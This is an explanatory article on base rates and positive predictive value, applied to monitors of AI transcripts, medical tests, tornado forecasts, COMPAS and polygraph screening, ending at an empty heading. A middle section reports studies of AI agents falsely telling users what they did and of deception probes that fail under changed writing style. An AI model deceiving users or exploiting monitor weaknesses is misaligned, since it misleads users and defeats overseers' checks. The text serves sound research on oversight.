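# What a positive result shows when the behaviour tested for is rare

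## Why can an accurate test be wrong about most of the cases it flags?

The positive predictive value of a test is the share of its positive results that are correct. It depends on the quality of the test and on how common the condition is in the group tested. When a condition is rare, most positives can be false even if the test seldom errs, because there are so many harmless cases that a small error rate among them produces more flags than the real cases do. This problem affects doctors who screen healthy people for disease, security staff who respond to intrusion alarms, and anyone who uses software to search an AI system's conversations for dangerous behaviour. Psychologists call it the base-rate fallacy when people fail to allow for how common the condition is.

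### The four outcomes

A yes-or-no test sorts cases, which are the units being tested and counted, such as messages, conversations, people or whole AI models. Whoever runs the test has to choose the unit first, because the figures depend on it. If one message in a fifty-message conversation contains a threat, that counts as one case out of fifty by message but one out of one by conversation.

A flagged case is a true positive if it has the behaviour and a false positive if it doesn't. An unflagged case is a false negative if it has the behaviour and a true negative if it doesn't.

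Suppose a monitor, a program that checks transcripts of an AI system's work for one kind of dangerous behaviour, reads a million transcripts. The behaviour occurs in 100 of them. The monitor catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900. These numbers are invented to make the example easy to follow.

| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
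| No flag | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The standard measures are all ratios of numbers in this table:

- Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all cases that really have the behaviour: 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%.
- Sensitivity is the share of real instances that the test flags: 90 in 100, or 90%. Other names for it are recall and the true positive rate.
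- Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the test leaves alone: 989,901 in 999,900, or 99%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the test flags. It equals one minus specificity, here 1%.
- The flag rate is the share of all cases that the test flags, rightly or wrongly: 10,089 in 1,000,000, or about 1.01%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are real: 90 in 10,089, or about 0.9%. Machine-learning papers call it precision.

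More than 99 of every 100 flags are therefore wrong. The group without the behaviour is so much larger that 1% of it (9,999 of 999,900 cases) far exceeds 90% of the group with it (90 of 100 cases).

Sensitivity and the false positive rate are each calculated down a column of the table, among cases whose true status is already known. PPV is calculated along the row of flagged cases. A reviewer with a flagged transcript knows the test result (the row) and wants to find out the true status (the column). Altman and Bland (1994) point out in *Diagnostic tests 2* that sensitivity and specificity do not answer that question.

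People find it hard to judge how likely a positive result is to be correct. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy, in a population where one person in 10,000 is sick. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick, a result that Axelsson admits surprised him too. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight such problems to 30 physicians and 56 students. Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% of participants answered incorrectly. The physicians did not do significantly better than the students on a score that combined correctness with confidence. The average score across all participants was negative, which means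 that confident errors outweighed confident correct answers. The sample was small, and the open questions accepted only the exact value give or take rounding, so some wrong answers may have been near misses. Earlier research reviewed in the paper finds that people who make these errors often mistake the sensitivity for the PPV or give the prevalence too little weight, and that people do better with counts of cases than with percentages.

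### Bayes' rule

The counts already contain Bayes' rule, the formula that turns a probability held before a piece of evidence into the probability held after it. Take any number of cases, N. The real instances number N × prevalence, and the test flags a share of them equal to its sensitivity. The harmless cases number N × (1 − prevalence), and the test flags a share of them equal to its false positive rate. PPV is the true flags divided by all flags. N appears in every term and cancels:

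PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)]

With the monitor's figures, the numerator is 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00009. The denominator, which is the flag rate, is 0.00009 + 0.01 × 0.9999 = 0.010089. Dividing gives 0.0089, or about 0.9%, as before.

Textbooks write the rule in the notation of conditional probability, where P(A | B) means the probability of A given B:

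P(behaviour | flag) = P(flag | behaviour) × P(behaviour) / P(flag)

The prior, P(behaviour), is the probability of the behaviour before the test, and the posterior, P(behaviour | flag), is its probability after the test flags the case. If nothing else is known about the case, the prior is the prevalence and the posterior is the PPV. The posterior can differ greatly from P(flag | behaviour), the probability that the test flags a case where the behaviour is present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* gives the example that 57% of the people who died in 2000 were senior citizens, though the chance that a senior citizen died that year was much lower. That chance is 57% multiplied by the ratio of all deaths to all senior citizens, which is small.

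A third version of the rule uses odds, and it is the easiest to do in one's head. Odds compare the cases that have the behaviour with the cases that lack it, so a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. Among flagged cases this comparison is simply true flags against false flags, and dividing the one by the other gives:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. It measures how many times more likely the test is to flag a real instance than a harmless case. For the monitor, it is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. Before the test, the odds that a given transcript contains the behaviour are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by 90, giving 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111. One real instance for every 111 false alarms is again a probability of about 0.9%.

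In this version, one factor is the prior odds, which express the prevalence in the population before testing, and the other is the likelihood ratio, which describes the test.

### When only the prevalence changes

Keep the monitor as it is and let it read four different sets of a million transcripts:

| Prevalence | Real instances | True flags | False flags | PPV | Factor by which a flag raises the probability |
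|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 90.9% | 9 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% | 48 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 83 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 89 |

The number of false flags hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all the transcripts are harmless in every row. The number of true flags falls by a factor of ten at each step, and once true flags are few compared with false flags, the PPV falls almost in proportion. Although the monitor's error rates stay the same, nine in ten of its flags are correct in the top row and fewer than one in a hundred are correct in the bottom row.

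This happens with real tests. Hefter and colleagues report a calculation by the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute, for rapid coronavirus antigen tests with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. The share of positive results that were correct (the PPV) was 2.0% when 5 in 10,000 people carried the virus and 81.6% when 1,000 in 10,000 did. Altman and Bland describe a study of liver scans in which 231 of 263 patients with an abnormal scan had abnormal pathology, a PPV of 88%, but three-quarters of all the patients in the study had abnormal pathology. In a clinic where only a quarter did, the PPV of the same scan would be 45%.

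For detectors of misbehaving AI systems, the prevalence is often an assumption. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors meant to predict unethical actions by language models, reports precision at an assumed prevalence of 8%. At that prevalence, the monitor in the example would have a PPV of 89%. The paper takes the 8% from the rate of malicious requests by users, as the closest available stand-in for the rate of misbehaviour by models, and acknowledges that the two are not equal.

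*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers a rarer event, an attack that takes control of an AI agent in the middle of a task. One of its detectors has an AUROC of 0.879, meaning a randomly chosen attacked run gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless run about 88% of the time. With the threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, its precision is 7.6% when 2% of runs are attacks, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. When 0.1% of runs are attacks, precision falls to 0.4%. Those figures imply a likelihood ratio of only about 4, so precision is low because the detector is weak as well as because attacks are rare.

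Tables like the one above hold sensitivity and the false positive rate fixed as prevalence changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats this as good enough for practical purposes, but adds that features of a study or a population can make both vary with prevalence. The false positive rate is an average over a particular mix of harmless cases, so it can change when the mix does. Even with prevalence fixed at 2%, the precision of the detector of hijacked agents is 11.7% if all the harmless runs are ordinary ones and 3.9% if all of them are of a harder kind that it flags more often.

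### What a flag achieves

A monitor with a PPV of 0.9% can still be useful. Here, a flag raises the probability that a transcript contains a real instance from 0.01% to 0.9%, about a 90-fold increase. The flagged transcripts make up about 1% of the total but contain 90% of the real instances. A reviewer would read 112 flagged transcripts, on average, to find each real instance, compared with 10,000 transcripts picked at random.

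The liver scan's PPV of 88% makes it look more informative than it is. Because 75% of the patients were ill to begin with, the odds of illness were already 3 to 1, and an abnormal scan raises them only to about 7 to 1, a likelihood ratio of 2.41. A flag from the monitor is far stronger evidence than an abnormal scan, even though the scan is usually right and the flag is nearly always wrong. PPV is the probability that a flagged case is a true one. To judge how much the test contributed, one has to compare PPV with the prior or look at the likelihood ratio. Altman and Bland warn, conversely, that a high likelihood ratio may show that a test is useful, but a positive result can still be a poor sign that the disease is present.

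A flag multiplies the odds by exactly 90, but the probability only by roughly that much. At a prevalence of 10%, a 90-fold increase would take the probability past 100%, and the actual increase is ninefold. When the behaviour is rare, odds and probability are nearly equal. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) therefore gives a shortcut for cases where true flags are far fewer than false ones, in which PPV is approximately the prevalence times the likelihood ratio. For the monitor, that is 0.01% × 90 = 0.9%.

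### Negative results, and the trouble with "99% accurate"

Of the 989,911 transcripts that the monitor does not flag, 10 contain the behaviour, or about one in 99,000. Rarity makes a negative result more trustworthy, just as it makes a positive one less so. Little of that trust comes from the monitor, because a transcript already had a 99.99% chance of being harmless before the test, and a negative result raises that only to 99.999%. Axelsson found the same for intrusion alarms and called it the base-rate fallacy in reverse. Harmless activity is so common that the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, whatever share of the intrusions the alarm detects. Even a monitor that caught none of the real instances would be right about 99.99% of the transcripts it did not flag. The 10 missed transcripts are a tiny share of the negatives but a tenth of all the real instances.

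Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that a test classifies correctly, has the same defect. The monitor classifies 90 + 989,901 of a million transcripts correctly (99.0%). A program that never flags anything classifies 999,900 correctly (99.99%), even though it finds no instances of the behaviour. Statisticians call this the accuracy paradox.

This problem has been known since the 1880s. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of a tornado forecasting experiment in 1884. His forecasts were right 96.6% of the time, but only 28 of his 100 tornado forecasts were correct, and he missed 23 tornadoes. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert replied that anyone could have scored 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions.

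A test is more accurate than a program that never flags anything only if more than half its flags are true, which means a PPV above 50%. Each true flag corrects one of the program's errors, and each false flag adds a new one. Finley had 28 hits and 72 false alarms, so he made 44 more errors than he would have made by never forecasting a tornado. When the behaviour is rare, a useful test will often be less accurate than never flagging anything. Finley's forecasts were still useful, because tornadoes occurred on 28% of the occasions for which he forecast one, compared with 1.8% of all occasions.

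Gilbert and the philosopher C. S. Peirce each proposed a replacement that same year, and both measures give a score of zero to a forecaster who never predicts a tornado. Peirce's measure equals sensitivity minus the false positive rate. Finley scores 0.523 on it, and the monitor would score 0.89. Gilbert's measure starts with the number of hits and the number of occasions when a tornado was forecast or observed, subtracts from each the hits expected from random guessing, and divides the first result by the second. Finley scores 0.216 on it, and the monitor would score about 0.009. The monitor's two scores differ so much because only Gilbert's measure depends on prevalence. The monitor distinguishes harmful from harmless transcripts very well, but harmful ones are so rare that nearly all of its flags are false.

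## How accurate must a test be before a positive is probably right?

A positive result is more likely right than wrong when true flags outnumber false ones, which means a PPV above 50%. In a million transcripts, 100 of which contain the behaviour, the monitor from the running example makes 90 true flags, so it must make fewer than 90 false flags on the 999,900 harmless transcripts. That requires a false positive rate below about 0.009%. The monitor's actual rate is 1%, about 111 times that limit.

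### The likelihood ratio a test needs

Bayes' rule in odds form gives the requirement for any prevalence and any target. If T is the PPV that the user wants, then:

likelihood ratio needed = [T / (1 − T)] × [(1 − prevalence) / prevalence]

The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, so the same equation also gives the largest tolerable false positive rate:

largest false positive rate = sensitivity × [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)] × [(1 − T) / T]

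The last two columns of this table assume the monitor's sensitivity of 90%.

| Prevalence | Likelihood ratio for a PPV of 50% | Likelihood ratio for a PPV of 90% | Largest false positive rate for 50% | Largest false positive rate for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 891 | 0.91% | 0.10% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 8,991 | 0.090% | 0.010% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 89,991 | 0.0090% | 0.0010% |

A PPV of 50% requires a likelihood ratio equal to the number of harmless cases for each real one. A PPV of 90% means nine true flags for each false one, so the likelihood ratio has to be nine times as high.

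Raising sensitivity does little to make a positive more likely to be right. If the monitor caught all 100 real instances instead of 90, its likelihood ratio would rise only from 90 to 100. The false positive rate has much further to fall, so it can be worth giving up some sensitivity to lower it. If a stricter setting halved the monitor's sensitivity to 45% but cut its false positive rate to 0.0045%, half its flags would be correct, although it would miss 55 of the 100 real instances.

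### How many harmless cases it takes to show this

A developer who claims a false positive rate of 0.009% has to support the claim with a trial on harmless cases. Suppose the monitor reads n harmless transcripts and flags none of them. If its true false positive rate is p, it passes over any one harmless transcript with probability 1 − p, and over all n of them, if they are independent, with probability (1 − p)^n. A high value of p would make such a clean run unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out the values of p that would give it less than a 5% chance, and the boundary lies where:

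(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. This gives the rule of three, which says that if an event occurs in none of n independent trials, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

The rule also gives the size of trial needed. To show a false positive rate below 0.009%, the developer needs to run the test on about 33,000 verified harmless transcripts (3 / 0.00009) with no false flags. Showing a PPV of 90% would take about 300,000 such transcripts.

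A monitor that only just meets the requirement, with a true false-flag rate of 0.009%, has only a 5% chance of getting through 33,000 harmless transcripts without a flag. To have a 90% chance, it needs a true rate of about 0.0003%, roughly thirty times lower than the requirement. A single false flag doesn't show that the monitor falls short, but the developer then needs about 53,000 harmless transcripts in total to reach the same confidence.

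A reviewer can verify a random sample by reading only the flagged transcripts and setting aside any that do show the behaviour, because nearly all the transcripts are harmless when the behaviour is rare. Getting independent trials is harder. Fifty messages from one conversation are not fifty independent trials, because whatever leads the monitor to flag one of them may lead it to flag the others.

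Medical tests have often reached the market with far less evidence. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* (Pugh, Fosdick and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of 47 COVID-19 antibody tests used in developing countries. Most of the tests' developers had fewer than 200 negative controls (samples known to lack the antibodies), and some had as few as 31. By the rule of three, 200 controls without a false positive show only that the false positive rate is below 1.5%, and 31 show only that it is below about 10%. Early in the pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended a specificity of around 99.5%, which would take about 600 controls to demonstrate.

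When a test produces a score, its threshold can be estimated from a small sample. Pugh and colleagues do this by fitting a statistical distribution to the highest-scoring 5% or 10% of the negative controls. In simulations with between 50 and 200 negative controls, this method had little bias for a target specificity of 99.5%, while methods that assumed a normal distribution were considerably off. The strict threshold could greatly reduce sensitivity, though. With the cutoff fitted to the top 10%, sensitivity was 91% for one real antibody test but 27% for another, whose positive and negative samples overlapped more. The method also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution's tail, and more so the further the target lies beyond the data. A false-positive target of 0.009% is more than fifty times stricter than the 0.5% in these simulations.

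### Why headline scores hide the problem

Many detectors give each case a score and flag those that score above a threshold the user picks. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it, AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a detector that scores every real instance above every harmless case. Sensitivity is calculated only from real instances and the false positive rate only from harmless cases, so a detector has the same AUROC whether half the cases are real or one in 10,000.

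AUROC also averages over false positive rates from 0 to 100%, although at a prevalence of 0.01% only rates below about 0.01% can give a PPV above 50%. Detectors with the same AUROC can therefore have very different PPVs. For example, hypothetical detector A ranks 90% of the real instances above every harmless case and places the other 10% at random among the harmless cases. Detector B scores 5% of the harmless cases higher than any real instance and the other 95% lower than every real instance. Both have an AUROC of 0.95. At a prevalence of 0.01%, A can catch 90% of the real instances with no false positives. B catches nothing until it has flagged 5% of the harmless cases, so its PPV is only 0.2% even when it catches every real instance.

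Precision does depend on prevalence, but a published precision reflects the prevalence in the test set. Developers often test on a set that is half positive. On such a set the monitor would have a precision of 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.01), or 98.9%, compared with 0.9% in the running example. To convert precision from one prevalence to another, express it as odds, meaning true flags divided by false flags, and then:

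precision odds in deployment = precision odds on the test set × (prior odds in deployment / prior odds on the test set)

On the test set, 98.9% of the monitor's flags are correct, which is odds of 90 to 1. The prior odds there are 1 to 1, so a flag multiplies the odds by 90. In deployment the prior odds are 1 to 9,999, so the odds that a flag is correct fall to 90 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.9%.

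This conversion works only if the published precision is exact enough. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a detector needs a precision of 99.99% on a half-positive test set to have a PPV of 50% in deployment. A precision rounded to 99.9% could mean a likelihood ratio anywhere from about 670 to 2,000. A small test set can't measure precision this finely either, because with 500 harmless cases a single false flag makes the false positive rate 0.2%. It is safer to publish the sensitivity and the false positive rate, with the number of cases behind each, and let readers supply their own prevalence.

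Researchers often recommend the precision-recall curve for rare events. It plots precision against recall (another name for sensitivity), and the area under it is called AUPRC. *Resolving power* (2023) explains that, for a given test set, each point on the precision-recall curve corresponds to a point on the ROC curve, so the two curves contain the same information. If one detector's ROC curve lies above another's throughout, AUPRC and the area under the ROC curve rank the detectors the same way. When the ROC curves cross, the rankings can differ, because AUPRC gives more weight to performance at low false positive rates.

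McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derive that weighting in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. Both measures use the false positive rates found when the score of each real instance is taken in turn as the threshold. AUROC is one minus the plain average of these rates. AUPRC first divides each rate by the flag rate at the same threshold, so false positives among the highest scores, where the detector flags few cases, count most. The researchers dispute the common belief that AUPRC is always the better measure when positives are rare. They argue that the choice should depend on how the detector will be used and how much harm each kind of error does. They also prove that choosing models by AUPRC can favour groups in which the condition is more common.

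When a monitor's flags go to a few reviewers, errors among the top scores matter most, so AUPRC suits it better than AUROC. The AUPRC still has to come from a test set with a realistic prevalence. On a half-positive set, detectors A and B have AUPRCs of about 0.97 and 0.85, so B looks fairly good. At a prevalence of 0.01%, the figures are about 0.90 and 0.001. But a realistic test set contains few real instances, and *Resolving power* notes that the precision-recall curve is then an imprecise estimate of the true one. Reporting sensitivity at a stated, very low false positive rate avoids both problems, because a tester can measure sensitivity on all the available positives and the false positive rate on all the available negatives, then calculate the precision at the realistic prevalence.

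### An example from language identification

Software that sorts web pages by language has to find a few thousand pages in a rare language among billions in common ones. *Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical classifier with 99% precision, 99% recall and a false positive rate of 0.01% on a balanced test set. It is then run on a web of 100 billion pages, 10,000 of them in the target language. The classifier finds 9,900 of these but also wrongly labels 10 million pages in other languages, so just under 0.1% of the pages it collects are in the right language. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example to argue that such software needs better estimates of how likely each language is beforehand.

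This classifier is much better than the monitor. Its likelihood ratio of 9,900 would give a PPV of about 50% at a prevalence of one in 10,000, but the prevalence here is one in 10 million. The figures fit a test set that is "balanced" in the sense of having equal amounts of text in about 100 languages. If half the test set had been in the target language, 99% precision and recall would imply a false positive rate of 1%, and the classifier would wrongly flag a billion pages.

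Caswell and colleagues ran into this problem when they used a language-identification model covering 224 languages on about 100 billion documents. On held-out test data, the model's median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96.8%. But when people checked the text it collected from the web, they found that for many of the rarer languages only around 5% was in the right language. Rarity was one of several causes. Half the text collected as Oromo, a language of East Africa, was English sentences that used the word "essay" at least three times, because some letter sequences in that word are very common in Oromo. Nigerian Pidgin was difficult because it resembles English, which is very common on the web. With word-list filters and a stronger model, the researchers raised the median precision from 5.5% to 71.2%.

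### The false positive rates of AI deception detectors

One common kind of detector for deception by language models is the linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the numerical activity inside a model as it writes a response. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published an influential one in February 2025. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives its AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999, and *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives its reported sensitivity as at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, rebuilt the probe, they could reproduce that result only by copying what looked like a mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile over individual tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of over whole responses. With the threshold set as the original paper described, sensitivity fell to 73.2%.

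In *AgentDecept*, a more recent study, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out everyday tasks that put them under pressure in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. An AI judge compared what each agent told the user with what it had done. The researchers fed the transcripts through a second model and trained probes on its internal activity. The judge found false claims in 37 of 332 runs by Gemini agents. On those 332 runs, the probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 7 of the 37 at a false positive rate of 1%, 21 at 2%, and all 37 at 5%.

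The table shows what these figures would mean at three assumed prevalences.

| Detector | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | PPV at 1% | PPV at 0.1% | PPV at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 probe, as published | 96% | 1% | 96 | 49% | 8.8% | 0.95% |
| 2025 probe, threshold corrected | 73.2% | 1% | 73 | 43% | 6.8% | 0.73% |
| 2026 probe, strict threshold | 18.9% | 1% | 19 | 16% | 1.9% | 0.19% |
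| 2026 probe, middle threshold | 56.8% | 2% | 28 | 22% | 2.8% | 0.28% |
| 2026 probe, loose threshold | 100% | 5% | 20 | 17% | 2.0% | 0.20% |
| Perfect sensitivity | 100% | 1% | 100 | 50% | 9.1% | 0.99% |

The 2026 rows are probably too favourable. Zhang and colleagues measured sensitivity per run but set the false positive rate per turn, where a turn is one step of the agent's work. Their runs averaged 16 turns, and each turn could produce a false flag, so the rate for a whole harmless run is likely to be higher than the table assumes. The sample is also small. Even if the probe had flagged none of the 295 runs without a false claim, the rule of three would still allow a false positive rate of up to about 1% per run.

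The bottom row matters more than the differences between the probes. At a false positive rate of 1%, no detector can have a likelihood ratio above 100, however sensitive it is, and at a prevalence of 0.01% about 99 of every 100 flags will be wrong. Yet researchers still commonly compare detectors at a 1% false positive rate. *Telling FIBS* (2026) does so and reports that, for each agent tested, the best probe flags more of the steps after misbehaviour begins than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3 does. On one large model the gap is 25 to 28 percentage points. A developer can use such a result to choose between detectors, but not to judge whether their flags would usually be right.

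The low percentages follow from the assumed prevalence, so they don't show that probes are unreliable in general. In *AgentDecept*, Gemini 3.1 Pro under pressure deceived the user in about 25% of the runs that the judge could decide. At that prevalence, a likelihood ratio of 28 gives a PPV of about 90%.

### When error rates change between the test and the field

All these calculations assume that the sensitivity and false positive rate measured on a test set also hold in a new population. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why these rates can change between populations for medical tests. Many diseases are a matter of degree. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for instance, when blood sugar exceeds a cutoff, and a test with some measurement error will mostly misclassify people close to that cutoff. The error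 rates therefore depend on how many people in the population are near the cutoff.

In the paper's simulations, a test was applied to two populations with the same cutoff for disease and the same prevalence, 20%. In the first, values formed a single, continuous spread, and the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In the second, the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups, and sensitivity rose to 98% and specificity to 99%. This raised the likelihood ratio from 17 to 98. A study can produce the second situation by taking its patients from a hospital and its healthy controls from the community.

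Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example. A family doctor reads that a new test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97%, based on hospital patients with infections and controls from an orthopaedic clinic. About 10% of the doctor's own patients with similar symptoms have a bacterial infection, so Bayes' rule gives a PPV of 78%. In a second study, of the general population, the sensitivity is 72% and the specificity 92%, which lowers the PPV to 50%. Using the right prevalence didn't correct the first estimate, because its error rates were measured on the wrong mix of people.

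A review of 23 meta-analyses of real tests, cited by Usher-Smith and colleagues, found a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about one in three. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage-point rise in prevalence. Within a single meta-analysis, sensitivity or specificity differed by 0 to 40 percentage points between the lowest prevalence and the highest. For CT scans for blood clots in the lungs, the estimated specificity was 97% where a quarter of the patients had clots and 58% where 82% did.

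The average trend slightly favours screening, since a test developed among likely patients tends to raise fewer false alarms among people at low risk. It is little help with behaviour that is already rare. Prevalences of 1% and 0.01% differ by less than one percentage point, so the trend would predict almost no change in accuracy between them. The kinds of real and harmless cases being tested affect accuracy more.

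The problem is more severe for detectors of AI deception, because researchers have few natural examples and usually have to stage them, often by instructing a model to lie. *Did you lie?* compares instructed lies with lies by 13 models that the researchers had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. It reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and is 0.5 for guessing. The 2025 type of probe scored 0.85 on the instructed lies and 0.52 on the trained ones. If its false positive rate had stayed at 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean a sensitivity of 5% and a likelihood ratio of 5.

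The training may not have caused that drop. The probe also did little better than chance when the researchers only instructed models to hide the belief about gender, so the kind of lie seems to have mattered. The researchers' own new probe asks the model whether it lied and reads its internal activity as it answers. Its balanced accuracy was 0.85 on those instructed versions and 0.65 across all the trained models. An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but the researchers had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning.

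*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) finds a similar gap within a single test set. Its detector separated instructed deception from truthful responses with an AUROC-type score of 0.90 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. For deception that the models produced without instruction, the score was between 0.53 and 0.72. Uninstructed deception is presumably closer to what a monitor would have to find in ordinary use.

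A good detector can score low on staged cases if some of them are mislabelled. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue, and Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence of such contradictory beliefs in most of the seven families of trained models they surveyed. If the model isn't lying, a detector is right not to flag it, but the detector's score still falls because the case is labelled as a lie.

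Harmless cases can be unrepresentative too, and for rare behaviour this does more damage. Halving the sensitivity halves the likelihood ratio, but raising the false positive rate from 0.009% to 0.9% cuts it a hundredfold. Cooney and colleagues set their probes' thresholds to flag 1% of a standard collection of responses to ordinary instructions. A deployed model also writes fiction, plays roles and drafts sales copy, which a probe might flag more often. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that changes in writing style alone could reduce near-perfect probes to chance on a 27-billion-parameter model. Training the probes on text in many styles restored an average AUROC of 0.983, even on styles absent from the training data.

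The 33,000 harmless transcripts in the rule-of-three calculation therefore have to come from the population that the monitor will read. Finding no false positives in 33,000 coding sessions doesn't show that the monitor's false positive rate is low on fiction. If fiction made up 1% of the transcripts and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of it, those errors alone would amount to 0.01% of all transcripts, which is above the 0.009% limit.

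## What has screening people for rare behaviour found?

By the 1950s, clinical psychologists had many tests for diagnosing patients or predicting how they would fare. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that a test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than predicting the most common diagnosis or outcome for every patient. Gilbert had used the same comparison to criticise Finley's tornado forecasts. A valid test, meaning one that separates two groups better than chance, can fail this standard if one group is much smaller than the other.

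Meehl and Rosen complained that psychologists could seldom check whether a test met the standard, because researchers almost never reported base rates. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* reports that Meehl and Rosen also noticed their colleagues tended to treat a test's sensitivity as its PPV.

COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, narrowly fails the standard on real data. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, calculated its error rates from public records of 4,743 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Out of every 1,000 defendants, about 173 were later arrested for a violent offence. The tool had labelled about 69 of them high risk, along with 76 of the other 827, so it was right about 820 people. Calling nobody high risk would have been right about 827. The label is still informative, because it raises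 the probability of a violent arrest from 17% to 47%. The tool's narrow failure could also be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the 47% figure runs from 41% to 53%.

The standard gives missed cases and false alarms equal weight. If a missed case does far more harm than a false alarm, a test that fails the standard can still be worth using.

### Looking for spies with a polygraph

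A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions, and an examiner judges from the recordings whether the person is lying. The US Department of Energy has used it to screen staff at its laboratories for spies and saboteurs. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculates what would happen if 10,000 employees took the test and 10 of them were spies. The calculation covers two settings of the test, one that catches most of the spies and another that avoids most of the false alarms. The last two columns below are calculated from the Council's counts.

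| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | PPV | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% | 5 |
| Strict | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% | 51 |

At the sensitive setting, investigators would have to look into 1,606 people to find eight of the ten spies. The strict setting reduces that to 41 people, but eight of the spies pass. The strict setting classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everyone without a test would classify 99.9% correctly. The test would need a likelihood ratio of 999 for spies to make up half of those who fail.

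All these counts are calculated from assumptions. The National Research Council chose the number of spies, noting only that the real proportion is presumably extremely low, and assumed an accuracy index (AUROC) of 0.90. Across 52 sets of laboratory data, it found a median index of 0.86, and most of that research had people lie about mock crimes. A screening examiner doesn't know what an employee might be hiding and has to ask general questions, such as whether the person has ever revealed classified information. Two employees with the same minor lapse may interpret and react to such a question differently. The Council concluded that accuracy was almost certainly lower in screening than in tests about a specific incident, but it could not say by how much. It reported that the agencies that screened employees did not collect data in a form that could be used to measure accuracy in the field.

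The calculation therefore uses a generous estimate of the polygraph's accuracy. Even if one employee in 100 were a spy, ten times the assumed share, most positive results would still be false. The PPV would be about 5% at the sensitive setting and 34% at the strict one.

The Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for security screening. It said that agencies, if they used it at all, should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee. Doctors also screen with imperfect tests, but when the disease is very rare, they either have a much more accurate test than the polygraph or can follow a positive result with a better test, which agencies cannot do.

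The Council also warned that officials who trust a passed test may relax other precautions. Several agencies reported that very few of their staff failed, and a programme can achieve that only by missing most of the deceptive ones. The polygraph might still deter spies or prompt confessions, but those effects depend on people believing that it works. The Council found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a polygraph than with an inert machine they believe to be one.

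The Department of Energy later narrowed its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. At the sensitive setting, this would cut the expected false alarms from about 3,200 to 400 or fewer. The share of spies among those who fail would rise only if spies were more common among the employees still tested.

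### The same calculation for computer intrusions

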